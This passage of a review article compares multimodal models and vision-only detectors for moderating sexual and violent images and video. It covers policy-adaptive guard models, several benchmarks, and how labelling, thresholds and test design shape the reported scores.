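PolicyShiftGuard-7B is Song and colleagues' own model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples, shuffling the order and labels of the policies. They then used 1,908 matched pairs, each showing the same image under one policy that blocks it and one that passes it. Part of the training penalty depends on both halves of the pair:

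penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_pass))

Here s_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, s_pass is its score under the passing policy, and m is the gap the team wants between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the gap is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. A model that gives the same score under both policies has a gap of zero and always receives the full penalty. When the team removed this term, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

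The model had an advantage on this benchmark because half of the cases use 16 policies that also appeared in its training. The other half use 12 new policies. On those, its F1 was 67.0, lower than Gemini's 74.2, but its shift score was still higher, at 70.4 compared with Gemini's 55.9.

Much of this contradiction is explained by one unusual policy from an identity-checking service, which blocks every picture that doesn't show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15.3% of the privacy cases right under this policy, while Gemini got 92.0%. Since this is the only new privacy policy, no picture's verdict can change between two of them, so these errors have little or no effect on the shift score. The new half also has only one nudity policy, so its shift score gives almost no information about nudity.

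SafeEditBench, which a different team built, provides better evidence that the training carries over to other rules. Song and colleagues report scores on it of 61.7 for PolicyShiftGuard-7B and 48.7 for its base model.

Written reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the shift score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general model, from 18.6 to 29.8, but the average time per case rose from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. Training PolicyShiftGuard-7B to reason before answering lowered its F1 to 64.6.

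### Were nudity and violence easier?

In the half of the test that used PolicyShiftGuard's training policies, nudity was the worst category for the strongest general models, GPT-5.4 (51.0% accuracy) and Gemini 3 Flash Preview (56.2%). They did better on violence, with 77.7% and 73.1%. Song and colleagues describe nudity and violence as easier for many models than brands, privacy or text because the evidence is easy to see, but their detailed results don't support this for these two models.

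Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that flagged nearly everything in that half, scored 82.4% on nudity, apparently because more than four fifths of the nudity cases there should be blocked. In the other half, GPT-5.4 scored 93.9% on nudity, but a tiny model that almost never flags anything scored 84.8%. The category scores depend too heavily on the share of cases that should be blocked to show which subject is easier.

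### Labels built from visible attributes

People didn't label the 2,000 cases one by one. Three multimodal models answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it contains exposed genitals or nipples, real graphic violence, or a news or historical record. The majority answer became one of the image's attributes. A fixed rule for each policy then turned the attributes into "pass" or "block". Part of the news archive's rule is:

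block if real graphic violence AND NOT news or historical record

All three models agreed on 97.5% of their answers. Most images lack most of the 53 attributes, so easy "no" answers probably account for much of this agreement.

The rules also don't always match the written policies. The general social media policy lists medical content as allowed, but its rule blocks exposed nipples unless the picture is art or shows a sport or cultural custom. A photograph from a breast cancer campaign would count as "block", so a model that relied on the list of allowed content would get it wrong. The game store's policy lists news records as allowed, but its rule blocks the photograph of the wounded civilian. It is unclear how many cases this affects.

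Under this labelling method, a vision-only detector could also adapt to different policies if it identified the same attributes correctly. Applying the same rules to those attributes would then get every case right. The operator could change policy by changing the rule, without changing the detector. The detector would suit both the news archive and the game store because it would report real and fictional violence separately.

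NudeNet's list of labels is too short for judging the same image under different rules, because it has none for art, medical teaching, swimwear or kissing. Such attributes are also harder for a detector to learn than body parts. News photographs, for example, have no characteristic shape to draw a box around, and Song and colleagues relied on multimodal models to recognise them.

Even a long list of attributes can omit something a future policy needs. None of the benchmark's nudity attributes covers breastfeeding, for example, so an operator who wanted to allow breastfeeding images would have to add an attribute and train the detector to recognise it. With a multimodal model, the operator could add a sentence to the prompt straight away, though the shift scores suggest that many models would not follow it.

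### Relaxed rules and new bans

*SingGuard* includes another test of changing rules, with 2,000 cases across many kinds of risk. Some of the content would be unsafe under the benchmark's default policy and some safe, but the correct answer depends only on whether a rule in the prompt covers it.

Models seem to cope better with relaxed rules than with new bans, but this may partly reflect how often they flag content at all. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, was right in 73.8% of cases where normally unsafe content had become acceptable, but in only 38.0% of cases where normally safe content had become forbidden. It therefore flagged 26.2% of the newly acceptable content and 38.0% of the newly forbidden content, leaving most of both unflagged.

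| Model and content | No rule covers it | A rule covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, normally unsafe | 26.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, normally safe | 5.6% | 38.0% |
| SingGuard slow mode, normally unsafe | 27.8% | 75.8% |
| SingGuard slow mode, normally safe | 8.4% | 57.0% |

(The benchmark counts unusable answers as errors, so the figures in the middle column could be slightly too high.)

A relevant rule raised Qwen3-VL-8B's flagging rate by 26 percentage points for normally unsafe content and 32 points for normally safe content. Since it responded to rules about equally in both cases, it did badly on new bans largely because it tended not to flag content of either kind. For SingGuard's slow mode, which checks the rules one by one, the increases were 48 and 49 points. But both models still flagged more than a quarter of normally unsafe content when no rule covered it, which suggests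 that they were partly applying standards from their training.

### Newer models and policies made of examples

Majumdar and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, in September 2026. They gave the models Bluesky's policy in increasing detail rather than comparing different policies. The models first received only short definitions of Bluesky's labels. Adding the detailed enforcement rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, F1 on 1,000 random posts was 0.60 for Gemini 3.5 and 0.41 for GPT-5.6.

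Detailed rules clearly influence these models, but the experiment doesn't test whether the models would reverse an answer when a rule changes. The F1 scores are imprecise because only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe. Llama Guard again scored poorly, with an F1 of 0.14 against 0.44 for the general model it is built on, and the full policy didn't close the gap.

The team also tried replacing the written policy with examples of earlier moderation decisions. Gemini 3.5 did almost as well this way, with an F1 of 0.59, but the best method of choosing examples took about three times as much time and money.

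*Case as Judge* (2026) takes the idea further with a system called CaseLaw. A model turns each post into a structured description, and the system retrieves similar past cases and decides the outcome by a vote of their labels. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library of cases without changing the model or its prompt. The researchers tested it on 50,000 posts, for 10,000 of which a change of policy alters the correct label. Moderators would still have to find and relabel the cases that a new rule affects, and a rule about something entirely new would have few precedents.

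## What direct comparisons have found for images and video

Multimodal models have usually outperformed vision-only detectors when researchers tested both on the same sexual or violent images. But the lead has ranged from almost 50 percentage points to nothing, and a few vision-only detectors have done better than the multimodal models. Much of the variation depends on which detector the researchers chose.

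### The original UnsafeBench results

In 2024, Qu and colleagues tested five vision-only classifiers and three multimodal models on UnsafeBench. The table gives their F1 scores, with a dash where a classifier doesn't cover the category. The last row gives the F1 score for flagging every image.

| System | Type | Sexual | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Multimodal | 0.847 | 0.738 |
| LLaVA | Multimodal | 0.780 | 0.550 |
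| InstructBLIP | Multimodal | 0.777 | 0.615 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Vision-only | 0.785 | – |
| MultiHeaded | Vision-only | 0.757 | 0.426 |
| LAION's detector | Vision-only | 0.738 | – |
| NudeNet's classifier | Vision-only | 0.624 | – |
| Q16 | Vision-only | – | 0.648 |
| Flag every image | – | 0.786 | 0.594 |

On sexual images, GPT-4V scored 0.22 higher than NudeNet and 0.06 higher than the Stable Diffusion filter. LLaVA scored 0.16 higher than NudeNet and matched the Stable Diffusion filter. On violence, GPT-4V scored 0.09 higher than Q16, while LLaVA scored about 0.09 lower. A reader could therefore use the same table to argue that multimodal models are far better, slightly better or worse, depending on which models and type of content they compare.

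GPT-4V was also the only system that clearly beat the flag-everything score for sexual images. The others could still be useful. A filter with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.73 would also have an F1 of 0.785, and many operators would prefer it to a program that blocks everything.

The results also depend on whether the images are real-world or AI-generated. On real-world sexual images, the Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.833, well above LLaVA's 0.674 and close to GPT-4V's 0.866. On AI-generated ones, LLaVA scored 0.866 and the filter 0.727. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated images, scored 0.815 on them, the highest of the vision-only classifiers.

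In *Advancing Content Moderation*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) also found that the size of GPT-4o's lead depended on which detector it was compared with. On 800 photographs of people, half of them nude, GPT-4o was right 96% of the time, compared with 87% for Microsoft Azure's moderation service. On 1,000 sketches, half of them pornographic, GPT-4o was right 95.4% of the time. That was 14 points higher than Azure's score but only 1.4 points higher than that of CoAtNet, a vision-only network from an earlier paper on sketches. AlDahoul and colleagues copied the detectors' scores from other papers, so a gap as small as 1.4 points shows very little.

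### Newer models on the same categories

GPT-4V and the original LLaVA date from 2023. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, published in March 2026, reports UnsafeBench scores for several later models and for its own guard, SafeGuard-VL.

| Model | Sexual | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL, full training | 0.890 | 0.705 |
| SafeGuard-VL, first stage only | 0.870 | 0.670 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0.819 | 0.592 |
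| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.729 | 0.575 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Llama Guard | 0.446 | 0.132 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.414 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.355 | 0.691 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 35.5% on sexual images, far below every vision-only classifier in the first table. If about 65% of the images were unsafe, as in the full sexual category, and the model's flags were at least as accurate as random ones, it caught only 22% to 24% of the unsafe images. A site that replaced even the old NudeNet classifier with this model would probably have let more sexual images through.

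SafeGuard-VL beat the Stable Diffusion filter by about 0.10 on sexual images. Its lead on violence is harder to judge because the team left Q16 out of their table. MultiHeaded is the only vision-only detector they report a violence score for, and SafeGuard-VL beat its 0.426 by 0.28. SafeGuard-VL's lead over Q16's score from the original study is less than 0.06. SafeGuard-VL also scored slightly lower on violence than GPT-4V had two years earlier.

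Xu and colleagues tested their guard model, SafeVision, and other models on VisionHarm-T, their own collection of images from LAION. Each model had to choose the right category out of ten.

| Model | Sexual F1 | Violence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVision-8B | 0.840 | 0.921 |
| GPT-4o | 0.790 | 0.620 |
| LlavaGuard-34B | 0.690 | 0.606 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.459 | 0.012 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 0.347 | 0.464 |

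SafeVision and GPT-4o found nearly the same number of violent images. Of the 118 in the test, the published rates imply that SafeVision found 105 and GPT-4o 103. SafeVision scored much higher on violence because GPT-4o also labelled about 111 other images as violence, compared with about 5 for SafeVision. Some of those 111 may show violence, such as someone threatening a person with a gun, but count as errors because each image has only one correct label and nearly half of the test images belong to a category for weapons and drugs. On sexual images, GPT-4o found 64 of 86 and SafeVision 63.

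InternVL2.5-26B's low scores are odd because Xu and colleagues had used it to build the collection, keeping an image only if this model and three others all confirmed its category. Yet when InternVL had to choose among the ten categories, it identified only 21% of the sexual images and labelled most of the unsafe images safe. It could evidently recognise sexual content when the question named it, but usually didn't flag it otherwise.

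Xu and colleagues also compared SafeVision with vision-only classifiers on outside datasets that each cover one kind of harm. In a test of nudity and pornography detection on 22,400 images, they reported accuracies of 0.969 for SafeVision, 0.932 for GPT-4o, 0.883 for Azure's service, 0.852 for LAION's detector and 0.438 for NudeNet. This time they used NudeNet's box detector rather than its classifier. GPT-4o led NudeNet by 49 percentage points and Azure by 5.

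The gap was smaller in a test of real-life violence detection on 11,073 images. SafeVision scored 0.877 and GPT-4o 0.872, while an open-source classifier called Violence-Detection scored 0.843, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.831. These figures need some caution because NudeNet's reported accuracy on the same images is 0.000. The researchers attribute such zeros to a lack of training on that kind of content, but the collection includes safe images, so even a program that flagged nothing would have an ordinary accuracy above zero.

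The base models in these image tests all came out in 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the newest general models can do. The scores also apply only to unaltered images, since deliberate changes can fool both kinds of system.

### How much training alone can change

A multimodal model may beat a detector because it reads context, because it is larger, or because its developers trained it on better examples. Researchers can test the effect of training by keeping the model fixed and changing only its training data.

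SafeGuard-VL is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training, so comparing the two shows the effect of training without any change in model size or context. The first stage, which taught the model to write explicit captions rather than to classify images, was enough to raise its F1 on sexual images from 0.355 to 0.870.

The wording of the training captions strongly affected the model's score. Across nine UnsafeBench categories, the model scored 0.417 before training, 0.532 after training on its own vague captions, and 0.670 after training on the corrected captions. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.722.

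The score for violence barely changed, going from 0.691 to 0.670 after the first stage and 0.705 after the second. One likely explanation is that Qwen's developers had trained it to avoid describing sex but not fights, so the new captions had less to correct. Another is that the remaining violent images are hard to classify for reasons more explicit captions don't address, such as the difficulty of telling whether a fight is real or staged.

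In Xu and colleagues' tests on VisionHarm-T, safety training improved accuracy more than increasing model size did. Training raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, from 36.9% to 91.8%, a gain of about 55 points. The 26-billion-parameter version without safety training got 53.4%, about 17 points more than the smaller model before training. SafeVision-8B got 92.0%, hardly better than the trained 2-billion-parameter model.

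The training and test images came from the same source, so these gains would probably be smaller on images from other sources. Still, the gap between an untrained general model and a trained guard can be larger than the gap between a typical multimodal model and a typical detector. A comparison between a trained guard and an old detector therefore can't show that reading context caused the difference.

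### The same training images, with and without a language model

Qu and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They trained PerspectiveVision and two kinds of vision-only classifier on the same 80% of UnsafeBench. All three used a CLIP image encoder, but only PerspectiveVision had a language model and a written list of unsafe categories.

The two vision-only methods were linear probing, which adds a single small layer to CLIP for each category, and prompt learning, the method behind Q16. The table gives F1 scores on the remaining fifth of UnsafeBench and on five outside collections.

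| Test images | CLIP, linear probing | CLIP, prompt learning | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, remaining fifth | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| Q16's morality-rated images | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's generated images | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's images | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
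| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| Outside average, as published | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
| Outside average, recalculated | 0.703 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.789 |

On UnsafeBench itself, linear probing scored slightly higher than PerspectiveVision (0.859 against 0.844), so the language model added no measurable benefit once both systems had learned from the same images. Training did improve LLaVA greatly, since it had scored only 0.549 across the whole of UnsafeBench without it.

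The outside collections seem to favour the multimodal model, with published averages of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.752 for linear probing. But three of the four published averages differ from the simple mean of the underlying scores. The simple mean of the five outside scores is 0.815 for PerspectiveVision and 0.703 for linear probing. The paper may have weighted the scores, though its prompt-learning average does match the simple mean.

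Prompt learning's simple average is only 0.013 below PerspectiveVision's and is higher than GPT-4V's. It outperforms PerspectiveVision on three of the five collections, including violent behaviour. Since prompt learning is vision-only, a lack of context alone can't explain linear probing's poor results elsewhere.

Prompt learning scored only 0.687 on UnsafeBench. The violent-behaviour collection is a poor test. Xu and colleagues used images from the same Roboflow project and report that none were safe. If the same is true of Qu and colleagues' set, a program that flagged every image would get a perfect score.

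Like UnsafeBench, the tests on the outside collections included no captions or policy changes, so they can't show whether a language model can use information that isn't in the picture.

### A test that would isolate context

To measure the effect of captions, researchers could keep the model, its training, the policy and the picture the same, and change only the caption. They would need photographs that are acceptable with one caption and harmful with another. For example, a photograph of a woman walking home could appear with the caption "First day at my new job" or "She's alone every night at ten".

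Each model would judge the photographs under four conditions:

- with no caption
- with the correct caption
- with a caption from an unrelated post
- with the caption but no photograph

Suppose there are 100 photographs with two captions each, and the correct answer for each photograph changes with the caption. A system that ignores captions gives the same answer both times, so it gets 100 of the 200 cases right but never both for the same photograph. If a multimodal model gets both right for 70 photographs, it must be using the captions. But if it also gets 55 pairs right without seeing the photographs, most of its success comes from the wording alone. Only the remaining 15 suggest that it needed to combine the photograph and the caption. The unrelated captions would show whether any extra text makes the model flag more photographs.

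A vision-only detector could in principle learn to recognise actions and relationships inside a picture, so these need a different test. Each pair of photographs would show the same people, objects and setting but different actions, such as a man pulling a woman out of the path of a car and a man dragging her towards one. Researchers would train a vision-only classifier and a multimodal model with the same image encoder on the same labelled pairs, then test both on new pairs.

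SafeEditBench comes close, but its edits often replace the offending object. If an edit replaces a weapon with a camera, a good weapon detector could tell the two pictures apart without recognising what anyone was doing.

### Violence as an event

Often no single frame of a video shows the violence in it. Suppose one frame shows a man standing with his arms out, and a later frame shows another man lying on the ground. The second man might have been pushed, or he might have slipped while the first tried to catch him. The two cases differ in the order of the frames and the movement between them.

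Software rarely processes every frame of a video, because a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 300. If it samples one frame per second, and the contact in a slap lasts a fifth of a second, it has a 20% chance of capturing that contact. Sampling every tenth frame raises the chance to 60%. Without capturing the contact, the model might still recognise the slap from the frames before and after it, but only if it can relate those frames to each other.

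A simple vision-only system scores each frame separately and combines the scores. Averaging them can hide a brief assault in a long, calm video. Flagging the video if any frame exceeds the threshold avoids that problem but adds false alarms. With 30 frames and a 1% false-positive rate per frame, this rule would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of harmless videos if the errors were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same errors, so the real figure would be lower.

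Vision-only systems can also use the order of frames. One common design uses a convolutional network to turn each frame into a vector, then passes the vectors in sequence to an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier frames. This design can learn to recognize a punch from its movement, but it can't use a scream, an off-camera gunshot or a spoken threat because it receives no sound.

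### Early tests on fights

In 2024, AlDahoul and colleagues compared multimodal models with vision-only detectors. Their 800 test videos, half of them violent, came from surveillance cameras and YouTube. The harmless YouTube videos showed activities such as sport, eating and walking. The researchers gave each model every tenth frame, without sound, and asked it to answer "violence", "fighting" or "normal".

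| System | Accuracy | Harmless videos flagged | Violent videos missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.8% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| EfficientNet with LSTM | 86.4% | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| MobileNetV2 with LSTM | 82.9% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 82.1% | 18.0% | 17.8% |
| Older network with LSTM | 73.4% | 30.2% | 23.1% |

GPT-4o missed one of the 400 violent videos but wrongly flagged 49 of the 400 harmless ones. Gemini missed 18 violent videos and wrongly flagged 18 harmless ones. Llama did slightly worse than two of the vision-only systems, so accepting several frames and a written question did not guarantee an advantage.

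The vision-only scores again came from other papers, which may have used different test videos. For Gemini, AlDahoul and colleagues counted a video as violent when Google's safety filter blocked it with medium or high probability. Most videos triggered the filter, so Gemini's 95.5% partly measures the filter rather than the model's own answers. The researchers didn't shuffle the frames or test single ones, so the results can't show whether the models used the order of events.

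### Models against human moderators

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The team works at Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable content. The study used one third of the videos to test a category called "death, injury and military conflict". It had no category for sexual content.

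The models received each video's title, any description, its thumbnail and a transcript, along with pictures from the first 60 seconds. Gemini received the video file itself. GPT and Llama received only key frames, which software had selected by looking for changes of shot. The team also tested each model on text alone. These are the results for death, injury and conflict:

| Reviewer | Pictures received | F1, text only | F1, all inputs | Recall, all inputs |
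|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | Video | – | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Video file | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Video file | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Video file | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Key frames | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Key frames | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Key frames | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

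Human reviewers did best, but Gemini 2.0 Flash found almost as many of the unsafe videos. Its main weakness was false alarms, with a precision of 0.86 compared with 0.98 for the reviewers. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.94 but missed more than a third of the unsafe videos. Its F1 score of 0.76 was not far above the 0.71 that would result from flagging every video in the category.

The three models that received the video file gained 9 to 14 points when they got pictures as well as text. The three that received key frames changed by between −1 and +2 points. Key frames taken at changes of shot can easily miss a blow in the middle of a shot, so the missing footage may explain the difference. But Gemini may also be better at interpreting pictures. The team would have had to give Gemini the same key frames to separate the two explanations.

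The experiment also had no condition with pictures alone. It therefore shows how much pictures add to text, but not how much a vision-only detector would gain from text, which is what the case against such detectors depends on.

Text sometimes misled the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama put a lawn-care company video titled "grass dealer" in the category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. The Gemini models labelled adult content about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". These words wouldn't have misled a vision-only detector.

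The figures for people may somewhat overstate their performance, because the reviewers' own judgements supplied the labels, although a senior colleague checked a sample and corrected errors. In one case, a reviewer passed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which every model correctly flagged. The senior colleague later overruled the reviewer.

*UNIVID* (2026) reports that its 7-billion-parameter model, built for moderating video, recognised more violations than GPT-4.1 in every area of an internal test, partly because commercial models refused to answer in 12.9% of cases. As with still images, training made a large difference between similar models. The model did far better than LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which has a similar design but lacks the moderation training.

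### Sound, speech and stray detections

The most controlled video study, *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, November 2026), tested systems on 799 clips from films, news and the web, of which 499 were violent. Each system had to decide whether a security operator should look at the clip.

The simplest system gave one audio-visual model the soundtrack and one frame per second. A second system converted the clip into text. It used object detectors to find people, weapons, fire and the like, and a multimodal model to describe every four seconds of video. Other software labelled sounds and transcribed speech. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, then read all of this text in order and made the decision.

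The two performed almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.968 and 0.967. A program that flagged every clip would have scored 0.77. Replacing Gemma with a larger, 35-billion-parameter model didn't improve the text-based system, which then scored 0.962.

Mokhtari and colleagues then removed one kind of evidence at a time from the text-based system, using only clips with speech or other sounds besides music. Sound labels added 0.012 to F1 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021). Speech added 0.005, which could be chance, and the two together added 0.017. The system, the clips and the language model stayed the same, so here the gain can only come from the extra information.

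That gain seems small given how often people used sound. Two annotators watched samples of the clips and recorded what they relied on. The first used sound or speech in 85.5% of the clips with sound that they thought an operator should see, and the second did so in 93.9%. But the first also used visual evidence in every such clip, so sound mostly confirmed what was already visible.

The software also missed many sounds that people noticed. Among segments where an annotator had relied on sound, it detected a violence-related sound in 76% of those showing shootings, but only 25% of those showing fights and 11% of those showing abuse. A better sound model might therefore add more than 0.017, particularly for violence at home, where much of the evidence may be cries and blows from another room.

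The study also shows that a language model can do worse when it reads a detector's output without its context. In this version, the model didn't get the complete list and had to search the evidence with tools, for example by asking for every mention of a gun. Its F1 fell to 0.935, although the same evidence was available.

The researchers examined 40 clips that the searching version got wrong and the full-list version got right. Thirteen were harmless clips that the searching version had flagged, eight of them based on false object detections. It flagged one of these eight solely because a detector had reported a rocket launcher and a pistol. The full-list version had the same detections, but it read them alongside descriptions of the scene that made them implausible.

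The sample was only eight clips, and the researchers picked them because the full-list version had succeeded. Even so, the clips show a multimodal system using context to correct an object detector's mistakes. An operator who already runs a weapon detector could do something similar by passing its boxes and a description of the scene to a multimodal model, rather than flagging every box.

Deciding when the violence happens is harder. Researchers score it by average precision over individual frames, which measures how well a system ranks violent frames above the rest. Mokhtari and colleagues list published results on the same dataset of 84.5% and 87.7% for two systems trained for the task, compared with 62% to 70% for four that used general models without such training. Their own audio-visual model reached 57% at best, partly because it gave each clip only one score. An operator could use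 their model as it is to choose which clips to watch, but a trained system would be better for cutting or blurring the violent seconds.

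## How test design turns model outputs into scores

To produce a score, researchers choose images, label them, convert each model's output into "flag" or "pass", and calculate a metric. Their choices at each step can change how the same models rank. Most of these choices are reasonable, but many help one kind of system more than the other.

### Choosing and discarding images

UnsafeBench's keyword searches also returned safe images that are hard to classify. One search phrase was "sensual dancing", which could easily return a couple dancing the tango. A detector that responds to bare skin and close bodies is more likely to flag that picture than a model that recognises the dance. Adding many images of furniture and landscapes to the test set would hide this difference, because almost any nudity detector correctly classifies those as safe.

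Qu and colleagues dropped 2,786 unclear images, which were 13% of the real-world images and 29% of the AI-generated ones. This was sensible because nobody could say what the right answer was, but a working filter has to flag or pass such images too. The published scores for AI-generated images therefore apply only to the clearer ones. It is hard to say whether dropping the unclear images helped vision-only detectors or multimodal models more.

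Xu and colleagues used four multimodal models to filter VisionHarm-T, so images that such models tend to misread probably never reached the test. They also fine-tuned one of the four, InternVL2.5-8B, to make SafeVision-8B. Using this collection to compare multimodal models with vision-only detectors would give the multimodal models an advantage.

The filter probably doesn't explain SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o, though. SafeVision was 8.6 percentage points more accurate on the filtered collection and 15.5 points more accurate on VisionHarm-C, a smaller collection of 2,863 images that the team built and labelled by hand.

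### What a kappa of 0.47 means

Two annotators who label images at random will still agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement that Qu and colleagues used, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. In UnsafeBench, 47% of the final labels were "safe", 31% "unsafe" and 22% "not applicable". If annotators picked labels at random in those proportions, two of them would agree on 0.47² + 0.31² + 0.22², or about 37%, of images. A kappa of 0.47 then implies that they actually agreed on about 0.37 + 0.47 × 0.63, or two thirds. (This is approximate, because it uses the final labels in place of each annotator's own choices.)

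Some of those disagreements were about whether an image was clear enough to judge, and the team later dropped many of the unclear ones, so agreement on the remaining images is probably higher. But annotators evidently disagreed about many images, and a label decided by a third person's vote may still be wrong.

Wrong labels limit even a perfect detector's score. In a hypothetical set of 100 images, 40 are unsafe, and annotators mislabel one in ten of the unsafe images and one in ten of the safe ones. They label 36 of the unsafe images and 6 of the safe ones as unsafe, for a total of 42. A perfect detector flags the 40 truly unsafe images, but only 36 of those flags match the labels, so its F1 is 2 × 36 / (40 + 42), or 0.88.

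A detector that had learned the annotators' habits could score higher than a perfect one, so any system trained on labels from the same people has an advantage. PerspectiveVision and the CLIP-based classifiers learned from four fifths of UnsafeBench, whose labels count painted nudity as unsafe, while GPT-4V had only a written definition. PerspectiveVision and the linear-probing classifier beat GPT-4V on the remaining fifth, and some of their lead may come from having learned the three annotators' judgements. Prompt learning, the other CLIP method, had the same advantage but scored slightly lower than GPT-4V.

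### Categories a detector was not built for

NudeNet can't detect violence, so researchers have to decide what to put in the violence column. Qu and colleagues left it blank, while Xu and colleagues entered 0.000. The choice makes a large difference to the average result. The table uses their accuracies on six collections, which cover hanging, weapons, nudity and pornography, smoking, gunmen and violence.

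| System | Nudity and pornography | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVision-8B | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| Azure's moderation service | 0.883 | 0.357 |
| LAION's detector | 0.852 | 0.184 |
| NudeNet's box detector | 0.438 | 0.073 |

LAION's detector scores 12 points below SafeVision on its intended task and 71 points below on average. Leaving a category blank when a detector doesn't cover it suits an operator who wants to know how well the detector does its intended task. Scoring that category as zero is closer to what happens if an operator relies on the detector alone to catch everything, although few people would use a nudity filter to look for unrelated content such as cigarettes.

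Researchers also have to decide what each detector covers. Qu and colleagues read each detector's documentation and examined its training data, then matched what they found to their 11 categories. They counted LAION's detector as covering harassment as well as sexual content, and its F1 score for harassment was 0.449. They assumed that the multimodal models covered all 11 categories.

Operators can also combine detectors. When Qu and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, the overall F1 was 0.665 across the categories the pair covers. GPT-4V scored 0.709 across all 11 categories. The sets of categories differ slightly, but the two old detectors together come much closer to GPT-4V than a table with many zero scores would suggest.

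### Which boxes count, and above what score

In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2026) tried to stop image generators from producing nudity, and counted a picture as a failure if NudeNet flagged it. The flagging rule varied between tests. For the Ring-A-Bell prompt set, they used NudeNet version 2 and counted four classes: exposed female breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia and anus. For three other sets, they used version 3.4 and also counted buttocks and male breasts. A picture of a shirtless man could therefore count as a failure on those three sets but not on Ring-A-Bell.

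Jain and colleagues also changed the threshold between tests to match earlier studies. They used 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 when counting nude pictures from a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev. They acknowledge that the scores can depend on the detector and threshold, and they applied the same rule to every method within each comparison.

A shared threshold can still favour one system over another. The next table shows invented scores from two detectors, A and B, for ten images.

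| Image | True label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Unsafe | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Unsafe | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Unsafe | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Safe | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 6 | Safe | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 7 | Safe | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 8 | Safe | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | Safe | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | Safe | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.45, detector A catches all four unsafe images and wrongly flags one safe image, while detector B catches three and wrongly flags two. At 0.6, neither detector flags a safe image, but A catches only two unsafe images while B still catches three.

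| Threshold | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Depending on the threshold, a researcher could truthfully report that A is better, that B is better, or that they are equally good. All three thresholds appear in published tests with NudeNet.

Rankings also reverse in real results. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, ran 79 Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts through a fast image generator, with and without ESD, a method that retrains a generator to avoid a concept. The published rates imply that NudeNet scored 56 of the original pictures above 0.6, and 53 of the ESD pictures. By that count, ESD made the generator slightly safer. But NudeNet's average score rose from 0.693 to 0.720, which suggests the opposite. A difference of three pictures is too small to support either conclusion.

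Giving each detector its own threshold doesn't guarantee fairness either. Xu and colleagues used 0.5 for NudeNet, 0.8 for LAION's detector and 0.9 for one weapon detector, while a second weapon detector flagged an image if it found any weapon at all. Different thresholds can be appropriate, because a score of 0.8 from one program may mean about the same as 0.5 from another. But the test set has to include safe images to show whether a threshold is too low. The weapon collection had no safe images, so reducing the first weapon detector's threshold from 0.9 could have raised its accuracy of 0.742 but not lowered it.

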